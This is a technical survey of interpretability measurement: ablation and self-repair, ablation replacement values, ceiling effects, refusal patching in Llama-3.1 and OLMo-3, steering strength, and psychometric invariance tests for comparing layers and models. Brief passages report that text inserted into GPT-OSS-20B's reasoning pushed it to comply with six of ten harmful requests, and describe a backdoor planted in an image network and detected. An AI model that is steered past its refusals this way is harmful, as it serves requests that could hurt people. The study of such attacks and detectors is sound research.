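A component's *direct effect* is what its output adds to a token's logit through the residual stream, with all other components held fixed. Its *total effect*, which ablation measures, also includes the changes it causes in later components. Early components act mostly through later ones. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) zeroed single heads in a small four-layer transformer partway through a sudden improvement in training. Zeroing a head in the first layer raised the loss by 1.0 nats or more (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while zeroing one in the second layer raised it by about 0.1. All later layers depend on what the first layer's heads extract from the input tokens, so this difference may greatly understate the second layer's contribution.

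Later components can also make up for the removal of an earlier one, which researchers call *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured direct and total effects for every layer of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, an ablation did less damage than the loss of the direct effect alone would have done. They had expected it to do at least as much, since it might also break later components. Early layers, however, had large total effects and almost no direct effect. When a middle layer was ablated, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes another attention layer increased its contribution, and late MLP blocks, which often lower the logit of the top token, lowered it less.

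At layer 23, a linear fit between direct effect and compensation explained 92% of the variance, so a single correction factor might work within that layer, but the factor changes with depth. Suppose a middle layer has a direct effect of 2.0 and later components restore 70% of it, leaving a total effect of 0.6. The last layer has a direct effect of 1.0 and no later components to compensate, so its total effect is also 1.0. An ablation study would rank the last layer higher, although the middle layer contributes twice as much in the intact model.

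Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work to single heads, ordinary text and several model families. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed it. It was incomplete on average and varied so much between tokens that no fixed percentage per layer could correct for it. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even raised the correct logit.

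Some self-repair happens without any component taking over. The final normalization divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its norm. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S$ is 2% larger than $S'$. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the norm offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

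More recent work shows that layers also counteract one another without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, a layer's contribution to the stream points partly against the previous layer's contribution. The average cosine between the two was typically between −0.15 and −0.3, and the pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer's output pointed more strongly against it. Removing a layer therefore also removes material that the next layer would have partly cancelled, and the amount cancelled depends on the depth.

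How much the next layer compensates for an ablation also depends on the checkpoint. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent compensation 5% of the way through training, but it had begun to appear by 21% and then grew stronger. The same ablation can therefore have a smaller effect at a later checkpoint, even if the ablated layer does as much as before.

### Choosing the replacement value

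*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation can do damage, *deletion* and *spoofing*. Deletion removes the information the component carried. Spoofing gives later layers a misleading replacement value, which either resembles the component's output for a different input or is unlike anything those layers received in training. Only deletion reflects how much the model depends on the component's information, and the amount of spoofing can differ between components.

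Zero ablation is a shared calibration because it replaces every component's output with zero. Mean ablation replaces each output with that component's own average. Suppose that, along some direction, head A's output ranges from 9 to 11 with an average of 10, and head B's ranges from −3 to 3 with an average of 0. Zero ablation changes A's output by about 10 and B's by at most 3, while mean ablation changes A's by at most 1 and B's by up to 3. If later layers are equally sensitive to both heads, A ranks higher under zero ablation and B ranks higher under mean ablation.

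*Resample ablation* substitutes the component's output on a random other input. Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, which uses the constant that changes the model's predictions least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(X),\, M(X)\big)\big],$$

where $M(X)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M_a(X)$ is its prediction with the component's output set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a smaller average effect, so anything above the optimal effect must be spoofing.

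The comparison covered the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. The model's task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The standard was *counterfactual ablation*, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal effect as a share of this effect (median) |
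|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the typical component, about 89% of the zero-ablation effect was therefore spoofing. This share varies across components, so zero ablation also reorders them considerably, as the correlation of 0.590 shows. Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard because its replacement values still carry information about the rest of the sentence. Optimal ablation requires a search for the best constant, and a poor search would inflate some components' effects. It also doesn't prevent later layers from compensating.

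The choice between replacing a head's output with zeros and with its mean matters less for a few very important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference within the variation between samples. But both tests removed the same five heads, so they don't show how the other heads rank.

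The effect is clearer when researchers look for a *circuit*, a small set of components that can do a task when the rest are ablated. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a circuit needed more components when the rest were set to zero than when they were set to their means. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that one known circuit preserved less of the model's performance under resample ablation than under mean ablation, and it warns that a different method might have led researchers to a different circuit.

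Zero ablation can still be the right choice. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used it to measure the effect of switching off a group of heads completely, which is also what matters for pruning. That effect includes the loss of each head's constant output, which mean ablation preserves by design.

### Outcomes near their ceiling

A probability can't rise above 100%, so strong interventions look more alike than they are when their effects are measured as changes in probability. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time. A patch in one layer raises the log-odds of refusal by 3, and a patch in another raises them by 6. The first patch raises the refusal rate to 95% and the second raises it to 99.8%. The second patch's effect is twice as large in log-odds but only about a tenth larger in probability.

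Reblitz-Richardson found that inserting text at the start of the reasoning GPT-OSS-20B writes before it answers could push the model toward either refusal or compliance, although the first test showed only the push toward refusal. In that test, text arguing that a request was harmful made the model refuse all seven harmless requests, while text arguing the opposite did not make it comply with any of seven harmful ones. The model already refused the harmful requests at the maximum rate without the inserted text, and zero out of seven is compatible with a true compliance rate of about 40%. When the test used a graded series of arguments, up to one stronger than the original, the model complied with six of ten such requests, and with five of ten in a repeat.

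Ceilings may also have affected the patching results in Llama-3.1-8B. Reblitz-Richardson exchanged content between matched requests and measured how far the activations moved along the model's refusal direction. In OLMo-3 the average change was −0.083. In Llama the changes varied in sign, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The same patch had a consistent effect on Llama's moral judgments, so the patch worked. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the varied results to saturation, because Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests. Saturation may be only part of the explanation, because a ceiling would normally make the changes small rather than erratic.

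### Refusal in Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3

A comparison of the same two models shows how much can depend on the layer. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured whether it is easier to push a model toward refusal than away from it. If $a$ is the effect of patching in harmful content and $r$ the effect of patching it out, the asymmetry score is

$$A = \frac{|a| - |r|}{|a| + |r|}.$$

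The score $A$ is 0 if adding and removing harmful content have equally large effects, and 1 if only adding it has an effect. For Llama, the test used 36 pairs of requests near the point where the model refuses half the time, so that refusal wasn't already close to its maximum. At layer 16, the effect of adding harmful content ($a$) was 0.142 and the effect of removing it ($r$) was −0.014, so $A$ was 0.82. OLMo's score at that layer was −0.20. The difference of 1.03 had a 95% interval of 0.16 to 1.61, and it suggested that adding harmful content can trigger refusal in Llama but removing it afterward doesn't reverse the refusal.

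Reblitz-Richardson then patched out the harmful content at several layers of Llama to see where this stopped working.

| Layer patched in Llama | Effect of removing harmful content | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.12 | Yes |
| 12 | −0.11 | Yes |
| 14 | −0.20 | Yes |
| 16 | −0.014 | No |

Llama's decision therefore seems to become fixed between layers 14 and 16. In OLMo, removing harmful content at layer 16 still had a clear effect (−0.62), so its decision becomes fixed at that layer or later. At layer 12, before either model's decision was fixed, the scores were −0.28 for Llama and −0.54 for OLMo. Both models were now easier to push away from refusal than toward it, and the difference between their scores had shrunk to 0.26.

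Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the difference at layer 16 arose because Llama's response was already determined by then. The change within Llama is well supported, because the 95% intervals for its two scores don't overlap. It is less certain that the difference between the models shrank. The interval for the difference at layer 16 includes 0.26, and the study gives no interval for the difference at layer 12. If the two models' errors are independent, their separate intervals imply a range of roughly −0.1 to 0.6 for the layer 12 difference. Effect sizes also varied between tests. A fuller run at layer 12 put the effect of removing harmful content from Llama at −0.57, five times the value in the table.

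The term "settled" also applies in only one direction. Adding harmful content at layer 16 still pushed Llama toward refusal, so the latch may be a real feature of that stage. The results don't show whether OLMo has a similar latch in a later layer.

Comparing Llama and OLMo at layer 12 still matches them by layer number. Their stages of processing match only in that the decision isn't settled in either model. It isn't settled in OLMo at layer 16 either, so we could also compare Llama at layer 12 with OLMo at layer 16.

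| Layers compared | Llama's $A$ | OLMo's $A$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 16 | 0.82 | −0.20 | 1.03 |
| Both at 12 | −0.28 | −0.54 | 0.26 |
| Llama at 12, OLMo at 16 | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.08 |

In the last comparison, the difference nearly disappears and its sign reverses. A stricter match would measure each model at the same distance before its own decision point, but OLMo's decision point is known only to be at layer 16 or later. Reblitz-Richardson also acknowledges that layer 12 was the researcher's choice from the range 8 to 14.

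Matching layers by number is appropriate for predicting what an intervention at a given layer will do. Matching by stage makes more sense for comparing how two models reach a decision, but it hides any difference in the layer at which they reach it. The finding that Llama reaches its decision at an earlier layer would be lost. Reporting the effect at every layer of both models would preserve both kinds of information.

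### Dividing by a reference patch

Researchers can also put effects on a common scale by dividing each by the effect of a reference patch. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. They also made a shuffled version that attached the answers to the wrong examples. They then intervened on the shuffled prompt and measured how far the intervention moved the model toward the right answer.

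Their reference patch replaces the last token's activations with those from the correct prompt, at a chosen layer and every layer after it. If $\Delta_i(c)$ is the gain from intervention $c$ on prompt $i$, and $G_i$ is the gain from the reference patch, the normalized effect is

$$E(c) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i(c)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i G_i}.$$

A value of 1 means the intervention helped as much as the reference patch, and values can exceed 1. One intervention was *steering*, which adds a vector to the activations. The vector was an average of selected heads' outputs on correct prompts, multiplied by 10 or 15.

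| | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from reference patch (nats) | 4.41 | 2.64 |
| Gain from steering (nats) | 2.40 | 2.17 |
| Steering, normalized | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Correct activation patched at one layer, normalized | 0.014 | −0.015 |

Steering had a larger effect in Qwen when measured in nats, but a larger effect in Llama when normalized. The normalized score is the fraction of the reference patch's gain that steering achieves, so it is the better measure if the two reference patches are equally successful. This is plausible because both patches made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 prompts. However, the intervals for the two normalized scores overlap, and the tasks differ.

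The formula averages the gains across prompts before dividing. Suppose an intervention gains 0.5 on each of two prompts, where the reference patch gains 2 and 0.1. Dividing the average gains gives 0.48, whereas averaging the two ratios would give 2.6, almost entirely because the reference gain on the second prompt is so small. Shih and colleagues checked that the average reference gain stayed positive whenever they resampled the prompts.

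The method fails if the average reference effect is close to zero. In Llama at layer 16, the effect of removing harmful content was −0.014, with an interval from −0.084 to 0.052. A restricted patch with an effect of −0.01 would be 71% of that estimate, 12% of the lower limit and −19% of the upper limit. The interval also includes zero, and the ratio grows without bound as the denominator approaches zero.

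Reblitz-Richardson encountered this problem when dividing the effect of a patch restricted to directions associated with morality by the effect of the full patch. For Llama's saturated requests, the interval for a comparison of these ratios ran from −2.3 to 4.9. Testing more requests of the same kind would not have helped, because the full patch had almost no room to change the outcome. At layer 12, where the full patch had room, the restricted patch reproduced 85% of its effect on refusal in Llama and 43% in OLMo.

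Using each layer's own full patch as the reference is a per-unit calibration. It shows which directions carry a layer's effect, but not how large that effect is. Dividing every layer's effect by one shared reference preserves the differences in size between layers.

### Steering strength and depth

A steering vector of fixed length, like a block's output, changes the residual stream's direction less in layers where the stream's norm is larger. Researchers can correct for this by setting the vector's length as a fraction of that norm, but this doesn't show whether the model would ever make such a change by itself.

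Shih and colleagues therefore compared their steering vectors with the natural difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts. The vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When they shortened the vectors to the natural length, the normalized effect fell from 0.54 to 0.007 in Qwen and from 0.82 to 0.017 in Llama. Full-strength steering evidently doesn't recreate the model's usual activations at that layer, so its success there is weak evidence that the layer normally represents the task in that form.

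At such lengths, a vector's direction may matter less than it seems. In Llama, a vector of the same length for a different task had a normalized effect of −0.03. In Qwen, the vector for a different task had an effect of 0.67, higher than that of the vector for the correct task, and a random direction reached 0.18. A strong steering result can therefore be specific to the task in one model but not in another.

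Reblitz-Richardson found a more extreme case when steering Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 with vectors as long as the residual stream or half as long. A direction for harmfulness changed none of the model's verdicts on 100 items, while random directions of the same length changed many because they pushed the model's preferences toward a tie. Counting changed verdicts would have made the random directions look more effective than the harmfulness direction.

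A steering vector's effect depends on the layer where it is added as well as on its length. In two models and four tasks, Shih and colleagues added a steering vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network. Steering at an early layer therefore seems to work by influencing many later layers, and a vector added near the end has fewer layers to influence. The network may also counteract early vectors more, since adjacent layers oppose each other most in its first two-thirds. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this opposition is why steering needs such large vectors, but they haven't tested the idea.

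Many studies report the best layer instead of choosing one in advance. Szablewski and colleagues, for example, scored steering by the highest result from three layers. This is a reasonable way to test whether steering can reveal a quirk at all. But the best layer may be at a different stage of processing in each model, and the highest of three noisy scores tends to be too high.

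## Testing comparability in a network, and how much of it is needed

Most of the corrections described so far each apply to only one kind of measurement. The psychologists' tests are more general, and researchers can run some of them on a network. The statistics are weaker there because a network has few units and offers little random sampling, but it also allows experiments that nobody could do on people.

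### What corresponds to what

Suppose a researcher ablates each head in two layers and records how much accuracy the model loses on each of five tasks. Each part of this study corresponds to a part of a questionnaire study.

| Questionnaire study | Ablation study |
|---|---|
| Group | Layer (or checkpoint) |
| Person | Head |
| Item | Task (or prompt) |
| Score | Loss of accuracy |
| Construct | How much the model depends on the head |

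The researcher can fit the factor model to both layers and check whether each task has the same loading and intercept in both. If equally important heads matter more for arithmetic in layer 20 than in layer 2, arithmetic shows differential item functioning (DIF) between the layers.

Samples in a network are small, though. The mathematics study compared pairs of countries with around a thousand students or more in each, while a layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads. Many metrics, such as a probe's accuracy, give only one number per layer. Each group then has a single member, so there is no variation from which to estimate a loading. Leitgöb and colleagues cite rough minimums of 30 to 50 groups for the methods psychologists use to compare many groups at once, and OLMo-2 1B has only 16 layers. A training run can have more checkpoints than that, but neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same model.

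The usual significance tests also assume that the researcher drew people at random from a larger population. A layer's 32 heads are all the heads it has, not a sample. Researchers can draw prompts at random, but not models. Trott points out that the available models don't represent all possible models, because their makers built them for particular research or commercial purposes.

The construct may also not exist in every unit, which is a more basic problem. An untrained model has no induction heads, but its attention heads still have prefix-matching scores above zero. Under the factor model, those scores would count as a low level of the construct. Before comparing levels, a researcher therefore needs evidence that each unit has the construct, for example that removing the highest-scoring head makes the model worse at continuing repeated sequences.

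### Experiments that only a network allows

An interpretability researcher can add a vector of known size to a layer, or train a model to follow a known rule, and see what the metric returns. Psychologists can't test a questionnaire this way, because they can't raise a person's aggression by a known amount.

Researchers can also change the weights without changing the function the network computes, as in the earlier example of rescaling a head's value and output matrices. If a metric changes, it depends on something other than that function. This test can reveal a bias that affects every prompt equally, which a comparison between prompts would miss. It covers only the changes researchers think to try.

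Retraining a model from new random seeds shows how much a difference between layers varies from run to run. If layer 8 scores 0.1 higher than layer 7 in one run, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, that result may be due to chance. However, new seeds don't reveal a bias that all runs share. If the model's design makes activations grow with depth, they will probably grow in every run.

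### When only some items behave alike

The psychologists' looser standards of invariance each rely on a different assumption about which items stay fixed.

*Partial invariance* requires equal loadings and intercepts for only some of the items and lets the others differ. A 1989 paper by Byrne and colleagues suggested that two equal items are enough. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, a few studies have found this insufficient, but a detailed 2019 simulation found that it works under various conditions. The method assumes that the researcher has correctly identified which items are equal. Researchers often free one parameter at a time, choosing the one that most improves the fit. With three layers, they could end up comparing layers 1 and 2 on one set of prompts and layers 2 and 3 on another.

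*Approximate invariance* is the assumption that every item may differ slightly between groups and that these differences cancel out. The usual version is Bayesian and starts from a prior in which the differences are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a small variance. A variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95% of the differences should be within 0.2 of zero. If one group differs a lot, the prior pulls its estimate toward the others. *Approximate Measurement Invariance* describes a trade-off in which allowing for small differences makes large ones harder to detect.

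The *alignment method* assumes that most items are the same in all groups and a few may differ a lot. It fits the factor model to each group separately, then chooses each group's mean and variance so that as many items as possible agree. One rule of thumb is that alignment works if fewer than 20% of the parameters differ between groups, although it has also worked when half of them did. Leitgöb and colleagues explain that its success depends on the pattern of differences rather than the percentage. Alignment finds the solution with the fewest differences, so it gives the wrong answer when the true solution has more.

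The earlier example with three items shows how much the assumption matters. Group B's construct level could be 2, the same as group A's, with one item too high by 0.9. It could also be 2.3, with two items too low by 0.3 and one too high by 0.6.

| Group B's level | Sum of squared differences | Sum of square roots of differences |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 2.3 | 0.54 | 1.87 |

Approximate invariance uses a normal distribution, which penalizes squared differences. It therefore favors a level of 2.3 for group B, so group B appears more aggressive than group A. Alignment typically uses a penalty close to the square root of the difference, which favors one large difference over several small ones. It gives group B a level of 2.0, the same as group A's.

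Alignment's assumption could be reasonable for a set of prompts in which one or two have odd wording. But looser standards of invariance can't solve the most common problem in networks, which is a change in activation scale. Doubling a layer's activations can double its readings on every prompt, and none of these methods would detect the change because they attribute whatever all items share to the construct.

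### Anchoring the scale with a planted signal

A planted signal can serve as an anchor from outside the set of prompts. The researcher adds a signal of known size to each layer, records the metric's reading, and uses that reading to convert the one for the *target*, the signal the researcher wants to measure.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for a planted signal of size 1 | 2 | 6 |
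| Reading for the target | 3 | 6 |
| Target in units of the planted signal | 1.5 | 1.0 |

After conversion, the target is stronger in layer A. Its raw reading is twice as high in layer B, but layer B gives a reading three times as high for the same planted signal.

Dividing the readings this way assumes that they rise linearly with the size of the signal and are zero in both layers when there is no signal. If layer A's reading is 1 with no signal, the planted signal adds only 1 and the target adds 2, so the target's size is 2.0 rather than 1.5. If layer A's reading is instead proportional to the square of the signal's size, the target's size is about 1.2.

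In this example, neither error changes the order. Layer A's reading for the target is higher than its reading for a signal of size 1, while layer B's two readings are equal. As long as readings rise with the signal, the target must be larger than 1 in layer A and exactly 1 in layer B. With other numbers, the order could change. If layer B's reading for the target were 7.5, dividing by its reading of 6 for a signal of size 1 would give 1.25, still below layer A's 1.5. But if layer B's reading with no signal were 5, the target's size there would be (7.5 − 5)/(6 − 5) = 2.5, which is above layer A's.

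Researchers can check both assumptions by planting signals of several sizes, including zero. Readings of 5, 6 and 7 for sizes 0, 1 and 2 would indicate a straight line that doesn't start at zero.

To use an anchor, the researcher must also choose explicitly what counts as a disturbance of the same size in both layers. A vector of fixed length is a much larger disturbance in a layer with small activations than in one with large ones. Defining size relative to the RMS of each layer's activations gives a different anchor and may change the order of the layers.

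Planting the signal in the prompt, for example by adding the same sentence to every prompt, avoids having to choose a vector length for each layer. But if the network discards that information before layer B, the reading there will be correctly low, and dividing by it would hide a real difference between the layers.

The planted signal should also resemble the target in kind and size. A signal as large as the steering vectors described earlier would calibrate the metric for values outside the range where the metric is used.

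### An existing test for circuit metrics

At least one project has adapted invariance testing to interpretability. *F07 — Measurement Invariance*, part of Mechanistic Validity's online framework for evaluating claims about circuits, is a test of whether a *faithfulness* score of 0.85 means the same thing on different tasks, such as choosing the right verb form or working out who receives an object. Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior. F07 takes the configural, metric and scalar levels from the factor model, but in practice it mainly tests whether faithfulness scores rank circuits in the same order under different conditions.

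| Result | Interpretation in the framework |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation above 0.9 | Comparisons between conditions are valid |
| Rank correlation from 0.7 to 0.9 | Order is comparable, but absolute differences are not |
| Rank correlation below 0.7 | The metric means different things in different conditions |
| More than 20% of items show DIF | Substantial lack of invariance |

Agreement in rank doesn't establish equal zero points or equal units. Suppose five circuits have faithfulness scores of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 on one task, and each scores 0.20 higher on another task because its prompts are easier. The rank correlation is 1, so the scores pass a rank test, but the best circuit on the first task gets the same score, 0.70, as the worst circuit on the second. Mechanistic Validity gives almost the same case as its example of an invalid comparison, in which less varied prompts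 make 0.85 easier to reach on one task.

The framework also tests individual prompts for DIF, which could catch a few prompts with unusual scores. It would probably miss an increase shared by all prompts, for the same reason that alignment would miss it. Scoring random circuits of the same size on both tasks would be more useful, because it would show how high a circuit with no special role scores on each task.

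A low value of the rank correlation is also hard to interpret, because the circuits' actual order may differ between tasks. For example, a circuit that identifies who receives an object may be poor at choosing verb forms. Then the metric would be working correctly, but someone using the test would wrongly conclude that the metric's meaning had changed.

With few circuits, a small change in ranking can also move the correlation across a cutoff. If two circuits with adjacent ranks swap places in a set of five, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.9, which is no longer above the highest cutoff. Yet five circuits in random order reach a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

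For comparisons between models, Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance* requires a classifier trained on the weights of GPT-2 small to do better than chance on another model, such as Pythia-160M. The metric must also not vary significantly between prompt templates (p > 0.05). Researchers who haven't tested invariance can't claim that a mechanism generalizes between architectures.

Requiring evidence before such a claim is sensible, but the pass mark for templates is easier to meet with a small sample. A difference of 0.1 between two templates may pass with ten prompts for each and fail with a thousand. A better test would set the largest acceptable difference in advance, say 0.03, and require the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit. Small studies would then usually fail because their intervals are too wide. Beating chance on a second model is also a weak requirement.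 It shows that the classifier picks up something the models share, but not that a score of 0.6 means the same in both.

### Deciding whether two mechanisms are the same

Comparisons between models first require deciding which parts correspond. Trott proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one model can match a mechanism in another:

- *Functional*: the two do the same job.
- *Developmental*: they appear at similar points in training.
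- *Positional*: they occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth.
- *Relational*: they connect to other components in similar ways.
- *Configurational*: they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights.

Trott considers the functional match the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same and treats the others as additional evidence. In a later summary, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott suggests testing function by knocking out each circuit and checking whether the models' behavior changes in similar ways. The study of previous-token heads measured only attention, so it didn't test function this way.

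These criteria help with configural invariance, but they can't establish that two scores have the same unit or zero. In Trott's data, the curves of previous-token attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The larger models' curves had higher peaks, but the correlations don't reflect this, because two curves can correlate almost perfectly even when one is twice as high as the other.

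*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task. If the models use the same algorithm, a model's activations should be no more similar to its own variant's than to the other model's. Their score, *congruity*, is 1 if the variant is closer half the time and 0 if it is always closer.

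Sun and Toneva tested congruity on transformers whose algorithms they knew because they had written them by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. This is good evidence that, for this task, congruity reflects which algorithm a network uses.

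The evidence from real language models is weaker. On sentences in which one person gives something to another, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier findings that the two families solve the task differently. But the families also differ in training data and design, which could make their activations less similar even if they used the same algorithm. The earlier studies also identified the components that Sun and Toneva altered, so an error in those studies could affect both the variants and the expected answer.

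Congruity also depends on the size of the alterations. Very different variants make it easier for another model to look equally close, so a congruity of 0.5 may not mean the same thing for two pairs of models.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare functions directly from the weights. Their *tensor similarity* is a cosine,

$$\mathrm{sim}(A, B) = \frac{\langle A, B\rangle}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert},$$

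where $\langle A, B\rangle$ is the average inner product of the two networks' outputs on random Gaussian inputs. The weights give this average exactly, without any sampling. Reordering neurons or rescaling weights in a way that preserves the function doesn't change the result.

To test tensor similarity, researchers planted a backdoor in a network that reads house numbers. During training, any image with a small black diamond was labeled 9. Comparing outputs on ordinary images did not reveal the change, but tensor similarity detected it and traced it to the output for 9. The method works only for networks that use multiplication in place of the usual activation functions, so it can't be used on a standard transformer.

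Two networks have a tensor similarity of 1 if their outputs differ only by a positive factor. If one network's logits are ten times the other's, both choose the same answers, but the network with the larger logits is far more confident. Tensor similarity does not measure this difference, so researchers need to decide whether scale is part of what they want to measure.

### Whether comparisons require invariance

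Psychologists disagree about how much invariance a comparison needs. Some, including Leitgöb and colleagues, hold that researchers must establish invariance before comparing means. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2025) reports that violations are common. In nearly half of the cases where even configural invariance failed, the number of factors differed between the groups.

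In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that failed tests often have a harmless cause. On a scale with fixed ends, a group whose average is near one end has little room to vary. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is 0.25 if half the group says yes and only 0.0475 if 95% do. Answers that hardly vary can't covary much, so the loadings change even if everyone understands the questions the same way. They also found that a lack of invariance made no difference to how their measures related to other variables.

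Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2023) that factor models for ordered answers can deal with the ends of a scale. They also object that checking a measure against other variables assumes the scores are comparable. *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias* supports the second point with simulations and survey data, arguing that results can fit a theory and still be biased. Welzel's group argue in their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), that the failures are a product of arithmetic, and they offer a mathematical proof.

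Welzel's group is right that a failed test doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently. But a compressed scale distorts comparisons of means regardless of what compressed it, as happens with refusal rates near their ceiling.

Other critics question whether a score must reflect a single hidden quantity. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of a survey that adds up units of beer, wine and spirits. The total is meaningful because of how the researcher defined it, even if people who drink more beer don't drink more wine. Robitzsch and Lüdtke, whom Bratt quotes, say that invariance tests shouldn't replace the "difficult non-statistical task" of showing that measurements are equivalent. In their view, researchers can still compare two groups' averages when some items behave differently in each group, though the result depends on which items they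 include and how much weight they give each one.

This argument works for some network metrics. A researcher can define a head's importance as the average accuracy lost on ten named tasks when the head is removed. Heads in different layers are then comparable on that average, even if arithmetic matters more in one layer and grammar in another. The ranking applies only to those tasks, and a different mix could reverse it. The argument doesn't help with the norm of a head's output before the output matrix, because the norm's unit can differ between layers however the researcher defines the average.

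Bratt compared simple country averages with factor scores that allowed for imperfect invariance, using measures of trust from 546,954 European Social Survey respondents in 39 countries. The results were practically indistinguishable, although the averages can make them look more certain than they are. But both methods used the same questions, so if a translation had raised every answer in one country, both would have been wrong by a similar amount.

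Averaging over many people removes random errors but not an error that everyone in a group shares, so it doesn't solve the problem, contrary to what some of the critics argue. A false difference of 0.9 stays at 0.9 however many people answer. Similarly, running more prompts doesn't change a layer's activation scale.

Kusano and colleagues go further in *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025), arguing that correcting for a lack of invariance can remove real differences. They compared how fair people in 30 countries consider their own society. Correcting the scores by alignment reduced the standard deviation between countries from 0.70 to 0.14. The uncorrected averages correlated more strongly with indicators of good government (0.60) than the aligned ones did. Kusano and colleagues take this as evidence that the original differences were real.

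*The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on that paper, shows why the correlation isn't enough. In its simulations, biased intercepts raised the correlation with an outside variable when the bias ran in the same direction as the construct, and lowered it when the bias ran the other way. A network metric that grows with depth only because activations do will likewise correlate with anything else that grows with depth, so the correlation can't show that the metric is comparable between layers.

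### Metrics that only have to predict

A researcher pruning a model needs to know how removing a head will affect the model, not what the head's score means. The critics' standard suits this purpose because the researcher can remove some heads and check whether their scores predicted the damage.

Pruning with one cutoff for all layers is also a selection decision, like hiring by test score, and Meredith considered strict invariance essential for such decisions. With people, part of the reason is fairness to each candidate. That reason doesn't apply to attention heads, so a biased score matters only if it makes the pruned model worse.

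That loss can still be large. Suppose a head in layer 2 scores 0.2 and removing it lowers accuracy by one point, while a head in layer 20 scores 0.3 and removing it lowers accuracy by half a point. Pruning the lowest-scoring heads first across all layers removes the layer 2 head before the layer 20 head, even though the layer 2 head is more useful. The researcher can correct this by ablating a sample of heads in each layer, estimating how the accuracy loss in that layer depends on the score, and ranking all heads by predicted loss. This puts the layers on a common scale for pruning, but it does not show that the original score measures importance in the same way in each layer.

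A probe that flags harmful requests also needs recalibrating when the model is trained further. If the developers want false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, they can use labeled examples to find the cutoff for each checkpoint, which might be 2.0 at one and 3.1 at the next. They also need to check how many harmful requests the probe misses, since equal false-alarm rates don't guarantee equal detection. The higher cutoff keeps false alarms at 1%, but it isn't evidence that the model now represents harm more strongly, because an overall increase in the size of the activations could also raise the cutoff.

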